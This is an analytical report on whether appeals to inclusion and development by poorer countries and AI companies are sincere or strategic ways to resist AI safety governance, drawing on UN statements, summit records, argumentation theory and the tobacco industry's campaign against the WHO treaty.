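# Appeals to inclusion and development as a way to resist AI oversight

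## The objection and the rules it is raised against

AI safety governance is the loose collection of laws, treaties, technical standards and pledges that governments and companies use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, and the dangers people associate with them, such as helping people build weapons or escaping human control. Governments have discussed these dangers at international summits since 2023. The European Union and a few American states have passed laws, and the large developers have published pledges.

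From early on, critics have repeatedly complained that this work reflects the priorities and interests of a few wealthy countries at the expense of the rest. This report calls this the rich-country-agenda objection. It belongs to a larger family of arguments, inclusion and development rhetoric, which appeal to poorer countries' voice, their access to AI or their economic growth. The report uses "rhetoric" as a neutral term for these arguments, whoever makes them and whether or not they are true.

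### Three claims in one objection

People usually state the objection in a single sentence, but it combines three claims that need different evidence. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements that governments made during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, and the three claims are fairly easy to tell apart in these statements.

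The agenda claim is that the rules address the wrong risks. Speaking for Nigeria, Vice President Kashim Shettima told the Assembly: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He granted that AI could serve war, then listed what it could do for health care, education and farming. (Nigeria had endorsed the first safety summit's declaration three years earlier, under the same president, so the remark is not good evidence that it rejects international work on AI safety altogether.) The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 is an example of a different list of risks. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategy's four headings, none of which is about weapons or loss of control. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies; system-level risks include bias and poor data protection;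 structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI; and the last heading covers threats to African values, including misinformation.

The voice claim is that the people affected by the rules had no say in them. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in the rule-making. This complaint is about procedure, so it could apply even to a sensible rule, and including those people in the rule-making could resolve it even if the rule stayed the same.

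One objection is that the rules will reduce poorer countries' access to AI or slow their growth. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave the most precise version. He took seriously the calls to "pace" (slow) the development of frontier AI, but warned that "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", by which he meant a way for a few countries or companies to control who gets the technology. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, but the gap he described already exists without any safety rule. Anyone who objects to a rule on these grounds needs to explain how it would widen that gap.

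Governments can also oppose regulation without appealing to inclusion or development. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised the Assembly that his country would not regulate pre-emptively, arguing that regulation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". His argument is based on liberty and does not depend on how developed Argentina is.

### Binding rules and voluntary ones

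How much weight the objection deserves depends partly on whether the rule it targets is binding or voluntary. A binding obligation is a duty in law or treaty that someone, typically a regulator or a court, can enforce. A voluntary commitment lasts as long as the party that made it chooses to keep it.

Few binding rules apply to frontier developers so far. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, including disclosure and, for models that pose "systemic risk", risk assessment and mitigation. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Both dates come from the policy chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. New York, through its RAISE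 Act, and Illinois have also legislated on frontier developers. The EU and California reserve their heaviest duties for developers above a threshold of computing power or revenue, which matters a great deal for the cost claim.

Company pledges, such as a promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but the code is meant to help firms comply with duties that bind them whether or not they sign.

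The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in September 2024. Okolo and Raji counted 16 signatories, none of which, as of July 2025, came from the Global Majority, their term for the marginalised countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. Yet Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had taken part in the drafting. A treaty with real inspections looks unlikely. Analysts at Chatham House, the London policy institute, argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home if it wishes, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights (a model's trained parameters) and training processes.

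The summits have produced declarations that nobody can enforce. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration on frontier risks, the UK government (2023) announced. The countries included China, Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists only the EU and ten countries, all wealthy, as signatories from the leaders' session. The next day, 27 countries and the EU endorsed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). At the next summit, renamed the AI Action Summit and held in Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China and India, signed a text on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the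 United States and Britain declined to sign, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, and the United States, Britain and China all endorsed its declaration, according to MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

The summit's title went from safety to action to impact in a little over two years. In his review essay *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who disapproves of the change, notes that Britain and the United States also renamed their AI safety institutes over the same period. He adds that many who attended the Paris meeting described it as closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI. The language of inclusion, though, predates the change of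 name. The opening paragraph of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) already uses the phrases "inclusive economic growth" and "sustainable development". Every party to these talks has used this vocabulary from the beginning, so an observer can infer very little from its presence in a speech.

The distinction between binding and voluntary rules matters more for some of the three claims than for others. An unenforceable declaration requires little from a poor country beyond its diplomats' time, so the cost claim is strongest against binding duties. The voice claim also applies to declarations, because early texts set the terms that governments later use in laws.

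### Who builds the models and who was in the room

The objection would be easy to dismiss if its factual premises were false. On the whole they are true.

Frontier development is extremely concentrated. The research chapter of the same Stanford HAI survey counts 50 "notable" AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Companies produced over 90 per cent of them, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42. The figures come from a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand. Its criteria include state-of-the-art results, historical significance and high citation rates, so a useful model built in Lagos for local languages might never appear, but the list is good enough to show who makes frontier systems. The computing power behind such models is also unevenly distributed. By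 2025 South Asia had 2 public or part-public AI supercomputers and the Middle East and North Africa had 3, compared with 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 85 in China.

These numbers support the voice claim, since a few countries make decisions that affect every other country. They fit the cost claim less well. If nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, a duty on them falls first on American and Chinese companies, and any cost to Kenya or Bangladesh would be indirect.

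Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sumaya Nur Adan argued in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that the Global South had too little voice in the forums discussing AI governance. Adan pointed out that the early talks took place mostly in the G7, a group of rich democracies; the OECD, where 4 of the 38 members were countries usually placed in the Global South; and the Global Partnership on AI, where 5 of the 29 members were.

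In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group convened by the UN Secretary-General, checked which of the 193 member states were party to each of seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN. These were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention, a Global Partnership declaration of 2022, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Seven states were party to all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none and 44 to only one or two, with sharp differences between regions.

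| UN regional group | States | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

This count is limited as evidence. Several of the seven texts come from groups with restricted membership, so outsiders were almost certain to score low. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Had it included them, few if any states would have scored zero. Six of the seven texts are also voluntary. The count does establish the voice claim, that wealthy states did much of the early work in forums most countries could not join, but it does not establish whether the resulting rules are wrong or costly.

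The 2024 figure of 118 is out of date, but no later count on the same basis seems to exist. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the advisory body while it drafted its report, still relied on the figure two years later, rounding it down to "fully a hundred". The Global Partnership has since grown to 46 member countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, though much of that growth came from its merger with the OECD's own AI work, which brought in mostly rich members. The Delhi declaration is a better sign of change, with 91 endorsements from states and international organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). In July 2026 the UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, in which every government has an equal seat. A second session will follow in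 New York in May 2027.

Adan also lays out a respectable case for small forums before arguing against it. Small groups agree faster. Most of the risk comes, for now, from the few countries that host the leading developers, so agreement among them might remove most of the danger. Rules that start in a small group can also spread, as the OECD's plan for a minimum corporate tax did to more than 130 countries. She replies that AI capabilities spread, so the excluded countries will matter later, and that exclusion breeds distrust. She cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which rich countries led and which seemingly faltered for this reason. She also warned that poorer countries might think a framework built around risks such as the spread of dangerous technology would hold back their development, a fair prediction given what Nigeria and Pakistan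 said three years later.

The evidence on the agenda claim is thinner. The UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only kind of participant to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This fits the claim that many states care more about acquiring AI than about restraining it. But the ranking compares governments with companies, academics and civil society, not poor countries with rich ones, and it does not show whether citizens of poorer countries share their governments' priorities.

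### The analyst's problem

The objection's meaning is not always plain, because the people who raise it ask for different things. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), three writers on technology policy in Asia, complain in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that a few wealthy countries and powerful companies still control the institutions of AI governance. They conclude that the region needs more oversight: trained regulators, auditors, testing tools, and far more discussion of catastrophic risk than it has had. At the General Assembly that same week, Türkiye's president demanded a UN convention on AI. Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with the support of 22 leaders. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) describes what is apparently the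 same coalition, and notes that the United States and China stayed out.

The analyst also cannot go by where a speaker comes from. "Global South" is a loose name for the countries of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia, which share no single position on AI. Stanford HAI's *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025) draws on interviews with 20 scholars and practitioners, who found that the term often implies a uniformity that does not exist. Many of them felt pressure to use it anyway because of how research funding works. Chesterman observes that companies have increasingly accepted regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal in practice. A company in that position has good reason to appeal to inclusion and development, because doing so sounds better than defending its own profits.

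People with different aims might all say, "A handful of rich countries are writing the rules for AI, and everyone else will bear the burden." A researcher in Nairobi might say it because nobody has tested the models her neighbours use in the languages they speak. A ministry might say it to win money for a national computing centre, or to keep a domestic firm out of a regulator's reach. A company might say it in the month that a new reporting duty takes effect. The claim that a few rich countries are writing the rules is largely true whoever makes it.

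## What an outside analyst can establish about motive

Suppose an analyst hears the rich-country-agenda objection from a company, a ministry and a researcher, and wants to know which of them means it. A speaker uses the objection sincerely if they would act on it even when doing so brought them no advantage. A speaker uses it strategically if they chose it because it helps to avoid or weaken a rule, whether or not the objection is true. Both definitions depend on what the speaker would have done in circumstances that may never arise, so an analyst cannot tell from a speech which one applies. Some uses also fit neither definition. A ministry that raises the objection to win money for a computing centre may care little about the principle and not oppose the rule.

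### Why self-interested speakers argue from principle

Most theory about insincere argument comes from settings far from AI. The social theorist Jon Elster drew his examples from the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789 to 1791. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French translation of a 1995 chapter, Elster (2005) assumes that every speaker is rational and selfish, which he admits is unrealistic, and asks why such people would argue when they could bargain or call a vote.

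Elster gives five answers. A speaker who seems to stand on principle, and so to prefer losing to compromising, can make others give way. Public-interest language also makes it harder for voters and rival groups to discover what a law really does, a point he takes from the legal scholar Jonathan Macey. Listeners with no stake in the matter may respond only to impartial reasons. A social norm may penalise openly selfish arguments. Finally, an impartial argument lets the losing side back down without humiliation.

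The first answer applies especially to speakers with little bargaining power, who Elster observes argue from principle where stronger parties would bargain. This is a reason for caution in judging the motives of poorer states. A government with no chips, no frontier developer and no large market has little to threaten anyone with, so it will appeal to fairness whether its grievance is sincere or calculated. Macey's point fits companies better, since they usually know more than legislators about what a technical rule would change.

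All five answers depend on an audience that believes some speakers are sincere but doesn't know which ones, because talk of inclusion can't hide another motive if everyone assumes it is a cover story.

Elster adds that an argument that suits its speaker too well arouses suspicion. Rich people who want a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else will do better to propose one that reaches some of the rich and some of the poor than to claim that their preferred cut will eventually help the poor. He also cites Yale University, which in the 1920s wanted fewer Jewish students but did not want to announce a quota. Yale adopted a policy of geographical diversity, which reduced admissions from New York, where many Jewish applicants lived, but could even help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee. An analyst therefore has reason to note a close match between principle and interest, but will miss more careful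 speakers by looking only for close matches.

When powerful speakers present their interests as a principle, they have to moderate their demands to make the principle plausible. Elster thinks that argument therefore tends to produce fairer decisions than bargaining does, even when everyone argues selfishly. He calls this the civilizing force of hypocrisy, though he describes his remarks on it as speculative. Damele takes up the idea for the Italian case in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*. The effect could plausibly occur in AI policy too. A company that has defended an exemption in the name of small developers in poorer countries will find it awkward to reject an exemption that covers those developers but not the company.

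Elster also distinguishes threats, which the speaker can choose whether to carry out, from warnings about things that will happen whatever the speaker does. Negotiators like to present threats as warnings, because a warning only has to be true, while a threat has to be credible. A union leader who says he will be unable to stop his members from striking has formally given a warning, though the employer may suspect that he has plenty of control over them. The distinction matters for claims that safety rules harm poorer countries. If an AI developer says that a testing requirement will delay its models in Africa, the analyst should ask who would decide on the delay. If the developer would, the statement is partly an announcement of its own plans and a poor forecast of what the rule itself would do.

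### Speakers trapped by their own words

In the early 1990s only three of the European Community's twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, favoured an early and firm promise of membership to the former communist countries to the east. Schimmelfennig (2001), in *The Community Trap*, traces the other members' reluctance largely to their interests. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland, for example, stood to lose farm and regional subsidies. The applicants had almost no leverage, because the EU accounted for roughly 40 to 65 per cent of most of these countries' trade, while they accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of its members' external trade on average. As this imbalance would predict, they at first got association agreements that did not promise membership and that protected EU producers of farm goods, textiles, coal and steel, the goods in which the applicants could compete.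 Yet in March 1998 the EU opened accession negotiations with five of them.

Schimmelfennig explains the change by rhetorical action, which he defines as the strategic use of norm-based arguments. Members of a community first declare their support for a principle, either because they believe in it or because the declaration is useful. Later the principle conflicts with their interests. Someone who would gain from the principle then points out in public that their behaviour contradicts what they said. They cannot reject the principle without damaging their standing in the community, so they stop objecting and have to behave as if they had meant it all along. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. He distinguishes it from persuasion because the people who stop objecting usually keep their old preferences.

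The Community had made many statements that could be used this way. Its founding treaty allowed "any European state" to apply, and its leaders repeated the pan-European promise in ceremonial speeches. François Mitterrand, later the most prominent sceptic of enlargement among them, said in 1980 that what people called Europe was a second-best option that could not represent the whole continent. During the Cold War these promises committed the Community to little in practice, because the countries concerned could not accept the invitation. After 1989 they could, and the promises became a burden. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has used the same method in his country's application to the EU, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*.

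Most statements about inclusion in AI governance probably still require nothing of the governments that make them. A government can say that every country should help write the rules without giving anything up, until someone proposes a forum with the power to bind that government. Entrapment is also likely to be weaker here than it was in Europe. Schimmelfennig notes that speakers who are held to a principle try to reinterpret it, question its relevance or appeal to a competing one, and that a clear and consistent standard makes this harder. The EU had fairly definite conditions for membership, but "inclusive AI" has no agreed meaning, so a government can define it loosely enough that offering a training course would qualify.

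### Studying argument without reading minds

Schimmelfennig says the true motives behind public statements are irrelevant to his analysis, since honest and opportunistic arguments both have real consequences. He acknowledges that this leaves him with no direct evidence that concern for reputation drove the decision to enlarge. Because his theory predicts silence, some of his best evidence is the absence of objections.

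Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, also want to study rhetoric without guessing at motive. They consider persuasion a problem for both theory and method, because showing that an argument persuaded someone requires knowing what that person believed before and after. They propose studying rhetorical coercion instead, in which a speaker wins by leaving opponents with no reply they could defend in public. An observer can look for this in the public record without determining whether anyone involved believed the argument.

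Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004) reached a similar position in *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*. They report that some of the theory they started from had misled them into thinking that negotiators who exchange reasons must be seeking the truth. When they studied actual negotiations, they found it "empirically impossible to ascertain with any certainty" what orientation a negotiator had. Diplomats work under instructions and justify almost every demand by appealing to some accepted norm or fact. In *Grenzen der Logiken und Logik der Grenzen*, Müller explains that pure arguing and pure bargaining are ideal types, and that in practice the two are always mixed.

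The team therefore stopped asking whether arguing occurs in negotiations and asked instead how it works and when it changes the outcome. It could study this by comparing what the parties wanted at the start with what they accepted, and by checking whether they gave the same reasons for accepting it. The researchers found that even strategic negotiators had to answer other people's arguments if they wanted to influence the talks, because those who merely repeated themselves could block an agreement but seldom shape one. An analyst can therefore record whether a government or company keeps objecting that oversight is a rich-country agenda after others have offered to fix the problem behind the objection. Continued repetition suggests a strategic motive, but engaging with the offer is weaker evidence of sincerity, since a skilled strategic speaker will also take it up and argue about its details.

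The political scientist Joseph O'Mahoney thinks that scholars, including Krebs and Jackson, have taken this caution too far. In *Why did they do that?* (2015), he accepts that nobody can directly perceive another person's thoughts. But he argues that no empirical claim is certain, and that evidence can still favour one reason for an action over another. He proposes choosing between possible reasons by consilience, which usually means agreement between different kinds of evidence.

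O'Mahoney also disputes the standard advice to prefer private documents to public statements, arguing that private settings do not systematically reveal true reasons. This seems right for lobbying. A lobbyist writing to a client has a reason to exaggerate the danger of a rule, and an official writing to a minister has a career to protect. But Elster expects people to express their interests more freely in private, as the southern delegates in Philadelphia did when they defended slavery mostly with threats to leave the Union. An analyst can accept both points, since private documents will often mention interests that public ones omit, and the people who wrote them may still be misleading someone.

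O'Mahoney has the stronger argument on the general question, because refusing to weigh any evidence about motive would mean treating even a confession as worthless. But his method suits this subject less well than his own, because he deals with individuals, mainly historical ones who left documents, while an analyst of current AI policy usually deals with governments and companies whose files are closed.

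### Cheap talk and costly signals

When files are closed, an analyst has to infer motive mostly from conduct. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct downside for the speaker. A costly signal is conduct that would harm a speaker who did not mean what was said, so it gives the observer evidence of sincerity. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2024) gives the usual reasoning for threats between states, which is that a costly threat is more credible because a state that lacked resolve might not be willing to accept the consequences of making it.

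Conduct is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere speaker would find it less worthwhile than a sincere one would, so expense alone is not enough. A large AI company might give universities in poorer countries millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but a company that wanted only to win future customers could do the same. It would be more informative if the company supported a reporting duty that applied to itself but exempted small foreign developers, because a company using those developers as a pretext would have little reason to do so.

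Talk can carry information even when lying brings no immediate penalty. Trager cites work by Anne Sartori, who argues that states want a reputation for honesty because they will need it in later bargaining. *The function of hypocrisy norms* makes a related argument in moral philosophy, that norms against hypocrisy exist to penalise false signals of commitment. Both mechanisms depend on an audience that remembers what people said and minds when they contradict it. At AI summits, the hosts and declarations change, and few governments face visible consequences for breaking old promises, so insincere statements there are probably less risky than in talks between two states that negotiate every year.

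### Three verdicts on words and conduct

An outside analyst can observe what a speaker said and did, and some of what the speaker stood to gain. The most defensible judgement is therefore about how well the speaker's words match their conduct. *Testing sincerity*, a study of Henry Kissinger's talks with the Chinese leadership in February 1973, describes a similar practice among scholars who analyse negotiation talk. They accept that any statement may be insincere, and take responsibility for showing whether it is consistent with the speaker's interests and earlier commitments.

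An analyst needs only three verdicts on whether a speaker's conduct fits the objection that AI oversight is a rich-country agenda. The conduct fits if the speaker had a real choice and acted as the objection would require. For example, a government that complains about exclusion might open its own rule-making to its poorer neighbours when it could decide alone. The conduct does not fit if the speaker had the power and occasion to act on the objection but did something that contradicts it. Otherwise the analyst cannot tell, because no occasion has arisen, the conduct is secret, or sincere and strategic speakers would have behaved alike.

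The last verdict will be common, especially for poorer states. A country with no frontier developer and no seat in the relevant forum has had few chances to contradict itself or to prove anything. Analysts who had to choose between "fits" and "does not fit" would tend to count this lack of opportunity for or against such countries according to their existing sympathies.

None of the verdicts is a finding about motive. Conduct may match a stated principle because the principle happens to serve the speaker's interests. It may fail to match because a government ran out of money, lost an election or gave in to a larger trading partner. But a mismatch, unlike an accusation of bad faith, is a fact that others can check and ask the speaker to explain.

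Motives are also often mixed. O'Mahoney distinguishes two ways an action can have several reasons. Reasons overlap when each independently favours the same action, as when a ministry opposes a licensing rule both because it would burden local universities and because it would burden a well-connected local firm. Reasons are nested when one serves another. O'Mahoney borrows an example from David Baldwin, in which an American tariff on cars reduces Japanese imports, which supports car prices, which saves the domestic industry, which serves the national interest. Likewise, a government could truthfully say that it opposes a rule to protect a company and that it protects the company to develop the country.

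People can also talk themselves into believing arguments that serve their interests. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that political parties act without conviction less often than their critics suppose, because they have a talent for forming temporary convictions that suit the interests of the moment. The legal scholar Louis Michael Seidman goes further in *Comments on Elster* (2009), asking whether anyone can really keep interest, passion and reason apart. The definition of sincere use avoids some of this difficulty, because it depends only on whether the speaker would still act on the objection if the advantage disappeared. Analysts can occasionally observe this after a company wins its exemption, by checking whether it keeps campaigning for developers in poorer countries.

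Governments pose a further problem because several people speak and act for them at once. The European Community declared in December 1989 that its path lay in "openness and cooperation" with the rest of Europe. In the association talks that followed, Portugal blocked freer trade in textiles, France vetoed concessions on beef and Spain held up an agreement on steel. The Community's conduct did not match its words, but the people who wrote the declaration may have been sincere and lost the argument at home.

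The same thing can happen inside one state. A foreign ministry might ask the UN for binding rules on AI while a technology ministry that wants foreign investment works to prevent them. The analyst should record which body spoke and which acted, and look for a decision by someone with authority over both, such as a cabinet or a head of government. Without such a decision, "does not fit" can still be the right verdict on the government as a whole, because that is what other countries have to deal with, but the verdict is not evidence about the motives of the foreign ministry's diplomats.

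### Motive and truth

An analyst who knew exactly why someone raised an objection would still have to determine whether it was correct. Schimmelfennig reports the common view that Britain's Conservative governments supported eastern enlargement because they hoped a wider Community would integrate less deeply. That may be true, but Poland's claim to membership rested on the treaty and its own democratic record, and an ally's ulterior motive did not weaken it. Similarly, a company trying to escape a rule may be right to complain that a small group makes the rules.

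A sincere speaker can also be wrong. A health ministry might oppose a foreign law on frontier models because it has misread the law's threshold and believes the law will apply to the small diagnostic model its hospitals use. Its good faith would be a reason to explain the law patiently, but its objection would still be mistaken.

Critics of AI companies and critics of safety rules are both tempted to skip this step, because exposing an opponent's interest is easier than answering their argument. The sociologist Karl Mannheim called this unmasking a "turn of mind" characteristic of the modern age. Ryan argues in *Unmasking turn of mind* that habitual unmasking rests on a misunderstanding of the world in which people make policy, and that it threatens the deliberation democracy depends on. The warning applies to any method for detecting strategic arguments, including the one in this section.

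Motive still matters in two situations. The first is when an argument relies on the speaker's word. If a company says a rule would force it to withdraw from thirty countries, and only the company has seen the figures, its interest in the outcome is a good reason to ask for them. The second is when negotiators need to predict how a critic will respond to a concession. If they offer a seat or a better rule, they can expect a sincere critic's opposition to soften, whereas a strategic critic will probably find a new objection. When an argument rests on public facts, such as how many countries helped draft a text, the analyst can check the facts and ignore who raised them.

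### An invented example with numbers

Analysts who still want to estimate how likely a use is to be strategic can apply Bayes' rule. More usefully, the rule also shows how far the estimate depends on guesswork. The analyst starts with the odds that the use is strategic and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each finding. The ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the use is strategic than if it is sincere. If 60 per cent of strategic speakers would ask for an exemption and 20 per cent of sincere ones would, a request for an exemption has a ratio of 3.

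This case and its numbers are invented. A large AI developer opposes a bill that would make it report serious incidents. The company says the bill would harm start-ups in poorer countries that build on its models. With no other information, the analyst starts from even odds that this use of the objection is strategic. The company asks for an exemption for itself (ratio 3). A leaked letter then shows the company telling a legislator that the start-ups would hardly notice the bill, and complaining about a delay to its next release (ratio 5). However, the company had sold access to those start-ups at a loss for three years before anyone proposed the bill (ratio 1/2).

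| Finding | Ratio if findings are independent | Running odds | Ratio if the first two overlap | Running odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | none | 1 to 1 | none | 1 to 1 |
| Asks for an exemption | 3 | 3 to 1 | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| Private letter contradicts public statement | 5 | 15 to 1 | 2 | 6 to 1 |
| Has paid a cost for the start-ups | 1/2 | 7.5 to 1 | 1/2 | 3 to 1 |

Odds of 7.5 to 1 are a probability of about 88 per cent. But multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent of each other among strategic speakers and among sincere ones, and they probably aren't. The letter's ratio of 5 compares all strategic speakers with all sincere ones. Among speakers who have already asked for an exemption, the ratio is likely to be smaller, because even the sincere ones tend to be companies with release dates to protect. If the ratio in that group is only 2, the odds fall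 to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

The starting odds matter as much as the ratios. An analyst who began by thinking sincere use three times as likely as strategic use would reach 2.5 to 1, or about 71 per cent, on the first set of ratios and even odds on the second. The same three findings can therefore support anything from even odds to near-confidence, depending on two assumptions that nobody can check.

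The ratios are less well founded than the arithmetic makes them seem. To measure one, a researcher would need a large set of past statements whose motives had been established independently. The closest available source is litigation that opened private files, as with the tobacco companies, but those cases came to court because somebody already suspected deception. Leaks have a similar bias, because a letter is more newsworthy when it contradicts a public statement. A ratio also depends on who is speaking. Asking for an exemption may be fairly good evidence of insincerity in a dominant company but almost no evidence of it in a small state that fears the cost of compliance, since a sincere government in that position would ask for the same thing.

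The calculation also covers only two kinds of speaker, sincere and strategic. The ministry that wants money for its computing centre is neither, as those terms are defined here, and if there are many such speakers, 88 per cent is too high even when every ratio is correct. Finally, speakers can learn what analysts count as evidence. If selling at a loss to start-ups in poorer countries became an accepted mark of sincerity, strategic companies would budget for it, and the ratio for such sales would move from 1/2 towards 1.

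## Two earlier campaigns and the evidence they left

Lawsuits in the United States led to the release of millions of pages of tobacco companies' internal papers, so analysts can compare what the companies said in public with what they said in private. Some of the papers concern the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that World Health Organization (WHO) member states adopted in 2003. During the negotiations, the companies argued that smoking was a rich-country worry and that the treaty would hurt the poor. This was the rich-country-agenda objection applied to cigarettes, and the papers show why the companies raised it. Facebook also appealed to the needs of the poor in India in 2015, when a proposed rule threatened its free internet service there, but far less is publicly known about its reasons.

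### The argument in the companies' files

*Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* (Weishaar, Collin and colleagues, 2012) draws on 119 documents from an online archive of the tobacco papers, 84 of them from British American Tobacco (BAT). The researchers searched the archive in English and German, reviewed over 4,500 documents and judged 1,366 of them relevant. They also used official records of the negotiations and 34 earlier studies.

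Weishaar and colleagues found 14 frames, or ways of presenting an issue that influence how people think about it. Eight appeared in the documents and six only in the earlier studies. One of the eight presented tobacco as a problem of high-income countries. They think the companies used this frame to divert attention from tobacco control and to stir up hostility. Other frames claimed that the treaty would damage economies, conflict with trade agreements or infringe national sovereignty.

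Roger Bate, an economist with long-standing ties to the industry, did much to develop the rich-country frame. In 1998 he suggested bringing together academics who worked on malaria to create tension between less-developed countries and the mostly rich members of the OECD. He wrote that "we can divide our opponents and win", and Philip Morris received the idea well. In 1999 Bate and a colleague published a book arguing that communicable diseases were the main health problem of developing countries and therefore the right focus for WHO. In October 2000, as formal negotiations on the treaty opened, he wrote to the *Financial Times* calling on governments to reject the draft.

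Bate's plan could have worked even if the malaria specialists were sincere. Malaria was killing huge numbers of people, and someone who had spent a career on it might well have wanted WHO to spend less on tobacco control. An observer who questioned such a person closely would have found real conviction and a reasonable case, but could not have seen the strategy, which was to gather these specialists and give them an audience.

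Martin Broughton, then BAT's chairman, used the same argument at the 1999 World Economic Forum meeting in Davos, where he pointed to the "real issues in the developing world like malnutrition, sanitation and infant mortality". Germany's cigarette manufacturers accused WHO of disrespecting the needs of the world's poor.

This was wrong as a claim about who would die from smoking. *Implementation of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in Africa* cites a projection that tobacco would kill 8.3 million people a year by 2030 if trends continued, 80 per cent of them in developing countries. But it also describes sub-Saharan Africa as in the early stages of the epidemic, with low smoking rates, so a health minister there in 1999 could honestly have put malaria first. That was still not a reason to delay the treaty, because countries where few people smoke have the most to gain from stopping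 the habit before it spreads.

The argument was about twenty years old when Broughton used it. In 1999 the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), Gro Harlem Brundtland, convened a committee of experts to investigate the companies' papers. Its report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), traces the strategy to a WHO conference on smoking in Stockholm in 1979. An industry consultant who analysed the conference expected WHO to accuse the companies of colonialism, for selling death to poor countries and draining their economies. He urged the companies to prevent "a Third World commitment against tobacco" and to win over as many developing countries as they could.

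Over the next decade the companies made a version of the colonialism charge against WHO. In 1984 a Philip Morris official recommended appealing to nationalism and the wish for development so that governments would resist the "do-gooders from WHO". A plan for the 1988 World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, proposed telling delegates that the industrialised world had forced the tobacco question on developing countries.

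WHO was the target of this campaign and also commissioned the inquiry, so the committee could have been biased against the companies when it read the papers. Readers can check its reading, because it quotes the papers at length and gives reference numbers for the originals. The committee also reports that most of the lobbying it found was open, and that some of the economic concerns the companies appealed to were legitimate.

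### A farmers' association that manufacturers directed

A front group is an organisation that presents itself as independent while an interested party funds or directs it. The tobacco companies had several, and the most important for developing countries was the International Tobacco Growers' Association, which said it represented local farmers. Weishaar and colleagues report that the companies formed it, and the World Health Organization inquiry found that they funded it and directed its work.

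The inquiry quotes a 1988 plan by INFOTAB, an information and lobbying body that the large manufacturers shared. Under the plan, manufacturers would control the association's main funding and could therefore control its politics. The association could then "front" for their lobbying at WHO and win support from countries that distrusted multinational companies. INFOTAB also supplied much of the association's content. One official described a publication issued under the growers' name as "a 100% INFOTAB product". In 1999 BAT's head of international development issues, Shabanji Opukah, wrote that the association should work for the company at "extreme arms length", with BAT in the "driver's seat".

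This arrangement worked because the farmers were real. Growers in Zimbabwe and Malawi depended on the crop, so a minister who met them was meeting people with a real stake in it. An investigator who checked only whether the association had real members would have been reassured.

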